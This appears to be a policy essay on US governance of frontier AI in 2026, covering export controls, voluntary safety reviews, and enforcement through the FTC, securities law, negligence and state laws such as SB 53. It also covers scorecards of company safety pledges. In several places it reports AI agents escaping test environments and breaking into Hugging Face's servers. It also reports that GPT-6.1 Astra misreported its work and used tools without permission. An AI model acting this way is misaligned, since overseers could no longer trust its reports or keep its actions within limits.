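A customer's lawsuit raised the same question on 23 June. By 27 June the government had partly lifted the controls and was deciding which companies could use Anthropic's models (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). It lifted the rest on 30 June after a review by Commerce (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A court may therefore never rule on whether the directive was legal. Anthropic complied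 within hours, and the dispute ended in 18 days, long before a court would normally reach a final decision.

The controls changed what companies did more quickly than any bill in Congress did in 2026. Anthropic trained a new classifier and promised to give the government earlier access to some future models. Two weeks after Anthropic had to shut down Fable, OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model, Ruwitch and Simon reported. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but the request must have been harder to refuse in late June than it would have been in May.

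The pressure was less useful for showing developers how to act safely, because Commerce set no standard that Fable had to meet. Other developers could not tell which weakness would bring a similar letter. They could learn only that it was wise to stay on good terms with the government, which a company can do without making its models safer.

### When "voluntary" is a misnomer

As soon as Trump signed Executive Order 14409, lawyers doubted that its review was really voluntary. Crowell & Moring called the order "technically voluntary" and the most far-reaching federal move into the AI market to date. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the review was truly voluntary among the open questions.

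A program can reasonably be called voluntary if a company that declines it is no worse off than if the program had never existed. The prospect of a general law meets this test if the law would apply equally to companies that joined and those that refused. Persuading companies to act before legislators do is ordinary politics, and the companies can lobby against the bill. Making participation a condition of government contracts usually meets the test too, because no company has a right to sell to the government.

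A program fails the test when officials use an unrelated power against a company for saying no. Hegseth went far beyond choosing another supplier when he told thousands of other businesses not to deal with Anthropic. Judge Lin found nothing in the 2010 provision that authorised such a boycott. The government can fairly reply that it has to act fast on national security and that judges know less than officials about military risks. These are good reasons for courts to be cautious, but they don't explain why officials were willing to negotiate with Anthropic a day after treating it as too unsafe for a defence contractor's accounting department to use.

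The role of threats is harder to establish for the pre-release review. The order has a clause against mandatory licensing, and no company is known to have suffered for declining the review. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic seven weeks before agencies finished the framework, so the letter cannot have been a punishment for declining to take part. But developers can see which powers the government has used and how little warning it gave, so a company may join out of fear even if nobody has threatened it.

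Michael, whose memo justified the designation of Anthropic, is now also a vice chair of the task force that follows up the Accord. Amodei signed the Accord four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. There is no evidence that the ruling influenced his decision, but if Michael asks Anthropic for an audit report, the company will have reason to worry about the consequences of refusing.

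The White House could reduce the problem by stating publicly that officials may not impose export controls or a supply-chain designation on a company because it refused to join the review. Companies probably could not enforce that promise in court, because the order creates no rights against the government. But a developer could still cite it, and officials would have to give another reason in writing for either measure. The unpublished framework may already contain such a promise, but a developer that has not seen the text cannot rely on it.

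## How existing law can enforce a voluntary promise

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also break a law. No federal statute requires developers to hire an outside auditor, but if a developer falsely tells customers or investors that it has hired one, regulators and shareholders can take legal action. In a lawsuit over an accident, a court can compare the developer's conduct with what careful developers do. California also requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety policies.

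### Deceptive claims and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect the consumer's decisions about the product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

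The FTC's cases against Facebook show how existing law can enforce a voluntary promise. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public, and that it had falsely claimed to certify the security of certain apps. Facebook settled and paid no fine, but it accepted an order that prohibited further misrepresentations and required outside privacy assessments for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC accused the company of breaking that order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year.

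The eight-year gap shows the weak point of section 5, which is that the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking a later order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money through the courts. A developer that breaks a promise for the first time might therefore face little more than legal fees and years of supervision.

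The FTC has also used section 5 to police a voluntary framework. A succession of transatlantic data agreements has let American companies join by certifying to the Commerce Department that they follow a set of privacy principles. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to be members.

The Accord would be harder to enforce this way because only some of its wording is specific enough. If a signatory says that an independent auditor has assessed its controls, the FTC can check whether that is true. The commitment that controls should keep models from hacking other systems is closer to an aim, and one such hack would not prove that the company lied when it signed. A promise about the future is generally deceptive only if the company did not intend to keep it, or falsely implied that it already had the means to keep it.

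A developer could also argue that it made its promise to the president, not to consumers. That argument would be much weaker if the company repeated the promise on a page selling its products. The December deadlines may also help the FTC, because a company that announces it has met them will be making a claim about the present.

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer, before the Accord was signed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The news came one day after the signing (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50 pages of demands each, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify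 in expanding AI safety probe*). The documents would let FTC staff compare what a company advertised with what it did, which they would need to do to prove deception. The demands are not accusations, and the investigation also covers unfair practices that involve no false statement.

Andrew Ferguson is both FTC chairman and a vice chair of the task force, so he could quickly open an investigation into a suspected breach of the Accord. But companies may wonder whether he will treat them all alike. Curi noted that Anthropic warned investors it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

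### Statements to investors

Investors can also sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 over a false or misleading statement if it was material, the company knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, they relied on it in buying or selling shares, and it caused their loss. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public, is easier to use because buyers do not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them.

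If a developer's registration statement described its monitoring as effective while an internal report had found large gaps, people who bought the shares could sue without showing which executives had read the report. This matters for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. Google, Meta and Nvidia already have public shareholders and report to them regularly.

The closest precedent for a false safety audit is the SEC's case against the Brazilian mining company Vale. In January 2019 a dam at one of Vale's mines collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates while telling investors that all its dams were certified as stable. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million. The SEC could challenge a specific claim because the certificates were either sound or unsound.

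Vague claims expose a company to much less legal risk. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit over an insurer's statements about its commitment to integrity and legal compliance because they were too general for investors to rely on. A court would probably treat "We take safety seriously" the same way. A 1995 law also protects many forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering.

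However, warnings can also mislead. In 2021 another appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned them about possible security failures without disclosing one it had already found. A developer whose agents have already escaped a test environment may likewise mislead investors by telling them only that this "could" happen.

Securities law protects people who lose money on shares. If a developer breaks a safety promise and its share price does not fall, shareholders have little to claim, even if the breach endangered many other people.

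### Negligence suits and insurers

People who suffer harm can sue a company for negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury or loss.

Voluntary standards can help define reasonable care. Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing and shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers could point to the incident practices that NIST, CISA and the NSA published in October 2026 and ask why the developer had ignored them. A jury could treat the practices as evidence of what a careful company would do, even though they were voluntary. A developer that had followed them could cite them in its defence.

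A company that follows a standard can still lose in court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugs lost a case over barges that sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Even if all six signatories of the Accord had equally weak controls, a court could find those controls unreasonable.

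Courts often let a jury see a company's own safety rules, but they generally do not treat a breach of those rules as automatic proof of negligence, partly because that would give companies a reason to set themselves lower standards.

Causation is the hardest element to prove. The hospital would have to show that the missing safeguard would probably have prevented the shutdown, which would require the developer's records and expensive experts. Courts also have to decide how far old rules on defective products apply to chatbots. According to Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025), seven suits filed against OpenAI that month raise this issue. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm.

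Insurers can act before anyone goes to court. Cyber insurers already ask customers whether they use basic protections, such as a second login step, and can charge more or refuse cover if they do not. An insurer could likewise ask a developer for its audit under the Accord. The insurer would have a financial reason to read the audit critically, which the developer's own auditor may lack.

Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The largest losses may be uninsurable in any case. In November Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Insurance is therefore likely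 to improve precautions against ordinary losses, such as stolen customer data, more than those against disasters.

### State laws that build on voluntary policies

California's SB 53 legally requires AI developers to follow their own safety policies. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold Biden used for his reporting requirement for developers. Its main requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

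Each of these large developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its internal use of models. The company can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

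New York's RAISE Act creates similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, which they did in 2026. The act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits a short list of intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage suicide or crime. A company has a defence if it finds a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

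| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | None; it covers developers and deployers in the state |
| Role of a voluntary policy | The developer must publish and follow its own | The developer must publish and follow its own | Following NIST's can support a defence |
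| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | No general duty |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $200,000 per violation that the company cannot fix, and up to $40,000 a day if it continues |

The Texas defence would probably be of little use to a careful frontier developer, which is unlikely to build a system with the intentions that the state prohibits. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, as first passed, offered a broader defence, because discrimination can happen without anyone intending it. A company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed NIST's framework.

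Other states have also legislated. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a Connecticut act of May 2026 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, and the state enforces it through its unfair trade practices law.

California's penalties are small for the companies they cover. The main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a company's revenue, and far less for Google or Meta. But the attorney general could allege several violations at once, and a public finding that a company had ignored its own policy would help people suing it for other reasons.

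In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. SB 53 lets each developer write the rules it must follow, so a developer can benefit from unclear wording.

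### What preemption would remove

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an order intended to stop states from regulating AI separately. He argued that they were creating "a patchwork of 50 different regimes" (quoted by Lathrop GPM). He set up a task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy, and told agencies to consider withholding some funds from states that have such laws. He also asked the FTC to explain when section 5 overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers. Section 5, which could be used to enforce a developer's promises, could therefore also be used to argue against state regulation.

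An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The department's first challenge was to Colorado's discrimination law, over which xAI had already sued. It filed a statement supporting xAI on 24 April 2026 and joined the case as a party on 5 May, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). A challenge to SB 53 would need different arguments, because that law requires disclosure and consistency and does not regulate discrimination.

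Congress could preempt state laws more easily. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, have stressed the need to regulate AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Congress is therefore probably less likely to override state laws without replacing them with federal duties, although Trump can veto any bill.

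Without SB 53 and the RAISE Act, no law would directly require a developer to follow its own safety policy. The developer could weaken or ignore the policy, and the FTC or shareholders could respond only if they found a misleading statement. Losing the two state laws would matter little if Congress enacted the same duty nationwide, which would also spare developers from reporting one incident under several sets of rules.

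States might still be able to use their general laws against fraud and deception, depending on how Congress worded the override. Most of the suits that states have brought against OpenAI are based on those laws.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's misrepresentations about ChatGPT and its careless release of the product contributed to shootings, suicides and addiction among minors. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, five of the ten counts rely on the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices act, and the others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state can therefore win on negligence even if its deception claims fail.

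Florida prosecutors had separately subpoenaed OpenAI for its policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, according to another Faegre Drinker note (2026). OpenAI denied responsibility for the shooting that prompted the inquiry and said ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. Iowa's attorney general accused the company of calling ChatGPT safe even though it gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so Trump's opposition to state AI laws has not stopped officials in his own party from suing under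 older state laws.

These suits will test how specific a safety claim must be to be enforceable. A court could treat "safe" as a general boast, or decide that parents reasonably took it to mean that ChatGPT would not encourage a child to self-harm. The second ruling would make it riskier for developers to advertise safeguards that often fail. It would have less effect on promises to test models for biological weapons risks, because few consumers read those before they subscribe.

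States can change companies' behavior without winning at trial, and a company that has to pay for safeguards has good reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children, then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

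In September, Florida went beyond OpenAI's advertising and asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The lawsuit may have caused the pause, but OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious, including the aftermath of the break-in at Hugging Face.

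States could take further action. A coalition of state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI in June, and the company said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) does not list the states). Another coalition demanded information from OpenAI after a security breach and said the company may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

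### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them.

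Bot Mutiny reports that the nonprofits list five practices they consider unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They allege that OpenAI took days to discover the July break-in, and that AI agents have since been linked to incidents involving an Australian health database and Georgia's vote counts. No court had ruled on the allegations by 13 November.

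Before a judge considers their claims, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property themselves. According to Swenson, they say they diverted resources from other work to respond to the threat from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, so the suit may meet this requirement.

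The order they want will be much harder to get. A judge may well decide that halting a whole line of research is a choice for legislators. A narrower order, such as one barring a company from running agents with internet access until it can monitor them all, would be easier to justify. The claim about hacking is the best basis for such an order because unauthorised access to computers is already illegal. However, the law usually requires intent, and courts have yet to settle whose intent counts when an AI agent acts unprompted.

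The suit's central complaint is that the companies are building dangerous systems at all, so it is a poor test of whether courts will enforce voluntary promises. It is more useful for seeing what happens to companies that speak openly about risk, because the nonprofits quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

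### Will companies promise less?

Companies may conclude that they should say as little as possible. It is easier to prove that a developer broke a promise to test every model for 30 days than a promise to do "appropriate testing," so lawyers who review a pledge before an executive signs it will tend to prefer the vaguer wording. They might also advise against publishing estimates of catastrophic risk that could later appear in a complaint.

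A joint promise can also expose companies to antitrust claims. Another lawsuit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development together, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Agreeing on a common safety test is easier to defend than agreeing to delay products, but the Accord's signatories also plan to meet regularly and set standards together. Companies that fear such suits may keep their joint standards too loose to affect anyone's release dates.

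The objection is most convincing for pledges that a company can decline to make. It is weaker for SB 53, because a large developer in California must publish a policy covering the listed topics and so cannot avoid liability by staying silent. Journalists and competitors can also compare that policy with other developers' policies. But California sets no minimum level of detail or safety, so developers can still write vague policies.

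Customers and insurers push companies to make specific promises, since "appropriate testing" tells them little about a model. Some specific promises also carry less legal risk than others. A developer risks little by accurately publishing the name of its auditor and the date of its last audit, but more by promising that no agent will ever escape.

States could give companies less reason to make vague promises by penalizing honest failures less than concealment. For example, a legislature could reduce the penalty for a developer that broke a measurable promise but reported it within days, and keep the full penalty for one that hid the failure. SB 53 partly does this by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith, but the exemption doesn't protect a company that openly admits to breaking its own framework.

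## What AI companies did with their earlier promises

AI companies have been making joint safety promises to governments since 2023, long enough to check what came of them. Checking whether a company kept a promise isn't enough, because it might have done the same thing without promising, and what it did may not have made anyone safer. For example, a developer that promises to describe what its models can do will nearly always do so, because the description also serves as advertising. But it would probably have published the description anyway, and publishing it doesn't make the model less dangerous.

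### The 2023 commitments

Fifteen companies agreed to the eight commitments in July and September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Trump did not undo the commitments when he revoked Executive Order 14110. Some of them called for outside oversight, but the Associated Press's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that they did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

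*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. For example, it splits the commitment to protect model weights into three indicators: secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it.

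A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required. The researchers searched for documents published up to 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

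The average score was 53.3% and the median was 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangers | 35% |
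| Information sharing | Exchange information on risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Guard unreleased weights against thieves and insiders | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Watermarking | Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
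| Research on societal risks | Study bias, privacy and other harms | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text lists it among 11 companies with no points for this commitment, while the tables give it all three points. Security is the weakest area by either average, which is worrying because anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

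The score for watermarking is high partly because half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and they got most of their points by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities and belonged to a forum for sharing information, a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every kind of risk the White House had listed. None of the companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

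### Disclosure, practice and the missing comparison

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

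Scores can also be too generous, because a company that publishes a good policy and then ignores it still gets the point. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes child sexual exploitation harder to detect.

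The researchers were stricter about companies' own claims of success. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers did not count information that was already public. Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for reporting software flaws, but did not say whether the program covered its AI systems.

The wording of the commitments also made compliance hard to judge. A company can "protect children" in many ways, and the White House never said how much would be enough. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any released at the time, while the September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. A July signatory could therefore argue that its promise didn't apply to a model no more powerful than GPT-4.

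The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the September group. These gaps do not show that signing early or joining the Forum made companies more careful, because both groups include many large developers that already had safety teams. The researchers also suspect that the July group's ordinary business fitted the commitments better.

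A better test would score companies on the same 30 indicators just before July 2023 and again later, and would include developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral. Suppose signatories' scores rose from 42% to 53% and non-signatories' scores rose by 9 points. The commitments could then explain about 2 of the signatories' 11 points. This would be a rough estimate, since companies that sign may differ from those that do not.

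The study also does not measure whether anyone became safer. For example, an insider-threat program earns the same point whether or not it ever prevents a theft.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made a more specific promise, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More companies had joined by the following February. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable unless reduced. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Details of the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

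At least ten of the original 16 companies had published a policy by March 2025, judging by *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR. The promise probably made no difference to some of them, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies in 2023 and Google released its own a few days before the Seoul summit. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first such policies in February 2025, the month of the French summit. They most likely did so because they shared a public deadline, which makes this better evidence that a promise changed companies' behaviour than anything in the 2023 study.

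METR's list shows only that the documents exist. Outsiders cannot easily check the promise not to develop a model above the thresholds, because each company sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

An earlier promise shows how companies can fall behind when they must do more than publish a document. At the British summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. As of late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the British institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

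### How company safety policies work, and how they change

In most of these policies, the company names a dangerous ability, describes the level at which it would become a serious threat, and lists the safeguards that a model at that level needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

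On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach this level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had warned two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that this might happen. This is how a safety policy should work, because the company reported an inconvenient result and said it had consequences. However, OpenAI itself wrote the definition, judged the evidence and chose the safeguards.

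A company can also rewrite its policy. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A count of broken promises will miss this kind of retreat, because the company drops the promise before acting against it.

### The newest scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, does try to capture it in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A panel of outside experts grades companies from A+ to F in six areas, using a survey of the companies and other evidence. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the winter edition of 2 December 2025 covered eight companies, and that five leading ones answered the survey for the first time.

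The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than people. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model works.

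The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute notes that all four have also abandoned earlier bans on military use since 2024.

The index and the 2025 study have the same top three companies, but in a different order. OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic in the study means little because the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their decisions. The bigger difference is in OpenAI's results: it met 83% of the study's indicators but received only a C in the index. These results are compatible because the study assessed whether a company had shown that it did something at all, whereas the index's reviewers judged whether it did enough.

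The index depends more on opinion, and its sponsor has strong views about AI, so a different panel might well give higher grades. It also has no comparison group. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These shifts could be due to changes in the companies' behaviour, better answers to the survey or the reviewers' judgement.

Four decisions made between March 2025 and November 2026 give better evidence of what companies do when a promise becomes hard to keep, which neither scorecard can measure.

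### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the 2023 commitments, Google promised to publish a report on every significant new model that they covered, including the safety tests it had run. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without such a report. About three weeks later, it published a short model card, a summary of how a model works and how the developer tested it. Critics complained that the card contained little about tests for dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller technical report in June.

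Google told the news site TechCrunch that the March version was experimental, that the company had already tested it for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. The rival explanation is that Google was racing to catch up with OpenAI and called the model "experimental" even though anyone with a free account could use it within days. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments as well. Google replied that it was keeping them.

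The promise had no deadline, so Google can argue that it kept it. But a safety report is most useful to outsiders when people start using a model. If Google really had finished its tests, it needed only to write them up sooner or postpone the launch by a few weeks. The delay may not have made the model more dangerous, but it kept outside experts from checking Google's judgement until the report was published.

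Wang and colleagues credited Google with six of the seven indicators for public reporting as of December 2024, but less than three months later, Google's reporting on its most important release of the season fell short of that standard.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other leading developer had a comparable document. In it, the company promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic weakened this promise in the policy's third version, released in February 2026, and no longer commits to pause training on its own, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

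Anthropic cited competition, arguing that if it stopped training and its rivals did not, they would take the lead, and it considers some of them less careful. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. The main change was that the promise had come closer to restricting what the company could do. There is no known case of the old policy forcing Anthropic to stop training, so the promise had been easy to keep until then.

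Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that AI companies had delayed regulation for years and so created the race they now use as an excuse, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cited Axios. His criticism fits the industry better than it fits Anthropic, which supported California's SB 53 in 2025.

Money may also have influenced the decision. The company filed for a stock market listing in the months that followed, according to The Next Web, and a company that wants to sell shares has good reason to remove a promise that could halt its main product. There is no direct evidence that this played a part.

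Anthropic changed its promise openly, which is better than quietly ignoring it. But the new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which the company agreed not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Its chief executive still says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This promise is much weaker because it depends on his opinion about AI in general rather than on whether a particular safeguard is ready.

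### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and a repost of its opening paragraphs describes the problems with the model (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Jain told the newspaper that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also more inclined to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

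The policy behind the decision is less clear. The Preparedness Framework's cyber threshold concerns what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. OpenAI has some kind of standard for behaviour, but there is no known published figure that the model missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule required the company to shelve the model or managers chose to.

OpenAI gave up the launch of a finished product, a real loss in a market where companies compete to have the best model. But the loss was temporary, because the company released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

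The announcement came one day before AI executives met Trump in Washington, when companies were under new pressure over how people could abuse their models (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face's servers that summer, and another break-in would have been disastrous for the company. A simpler commercial explanation is that customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

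The political explanation probably accounts for the publicity better than for the decision itself. Jain gave the Journal an interview, so OpenAI had some influence over how the news came out. But a company looking for good publicity could have announced something that cost it less than cancelling its next product. Of the four decisions, this is the clearest case of a developer holding back a finished model because of its own safety tests. The cancellation presumably spared users some harm, although people inside OpenAI may have kept using the model.

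### Anthropic's six-week delay

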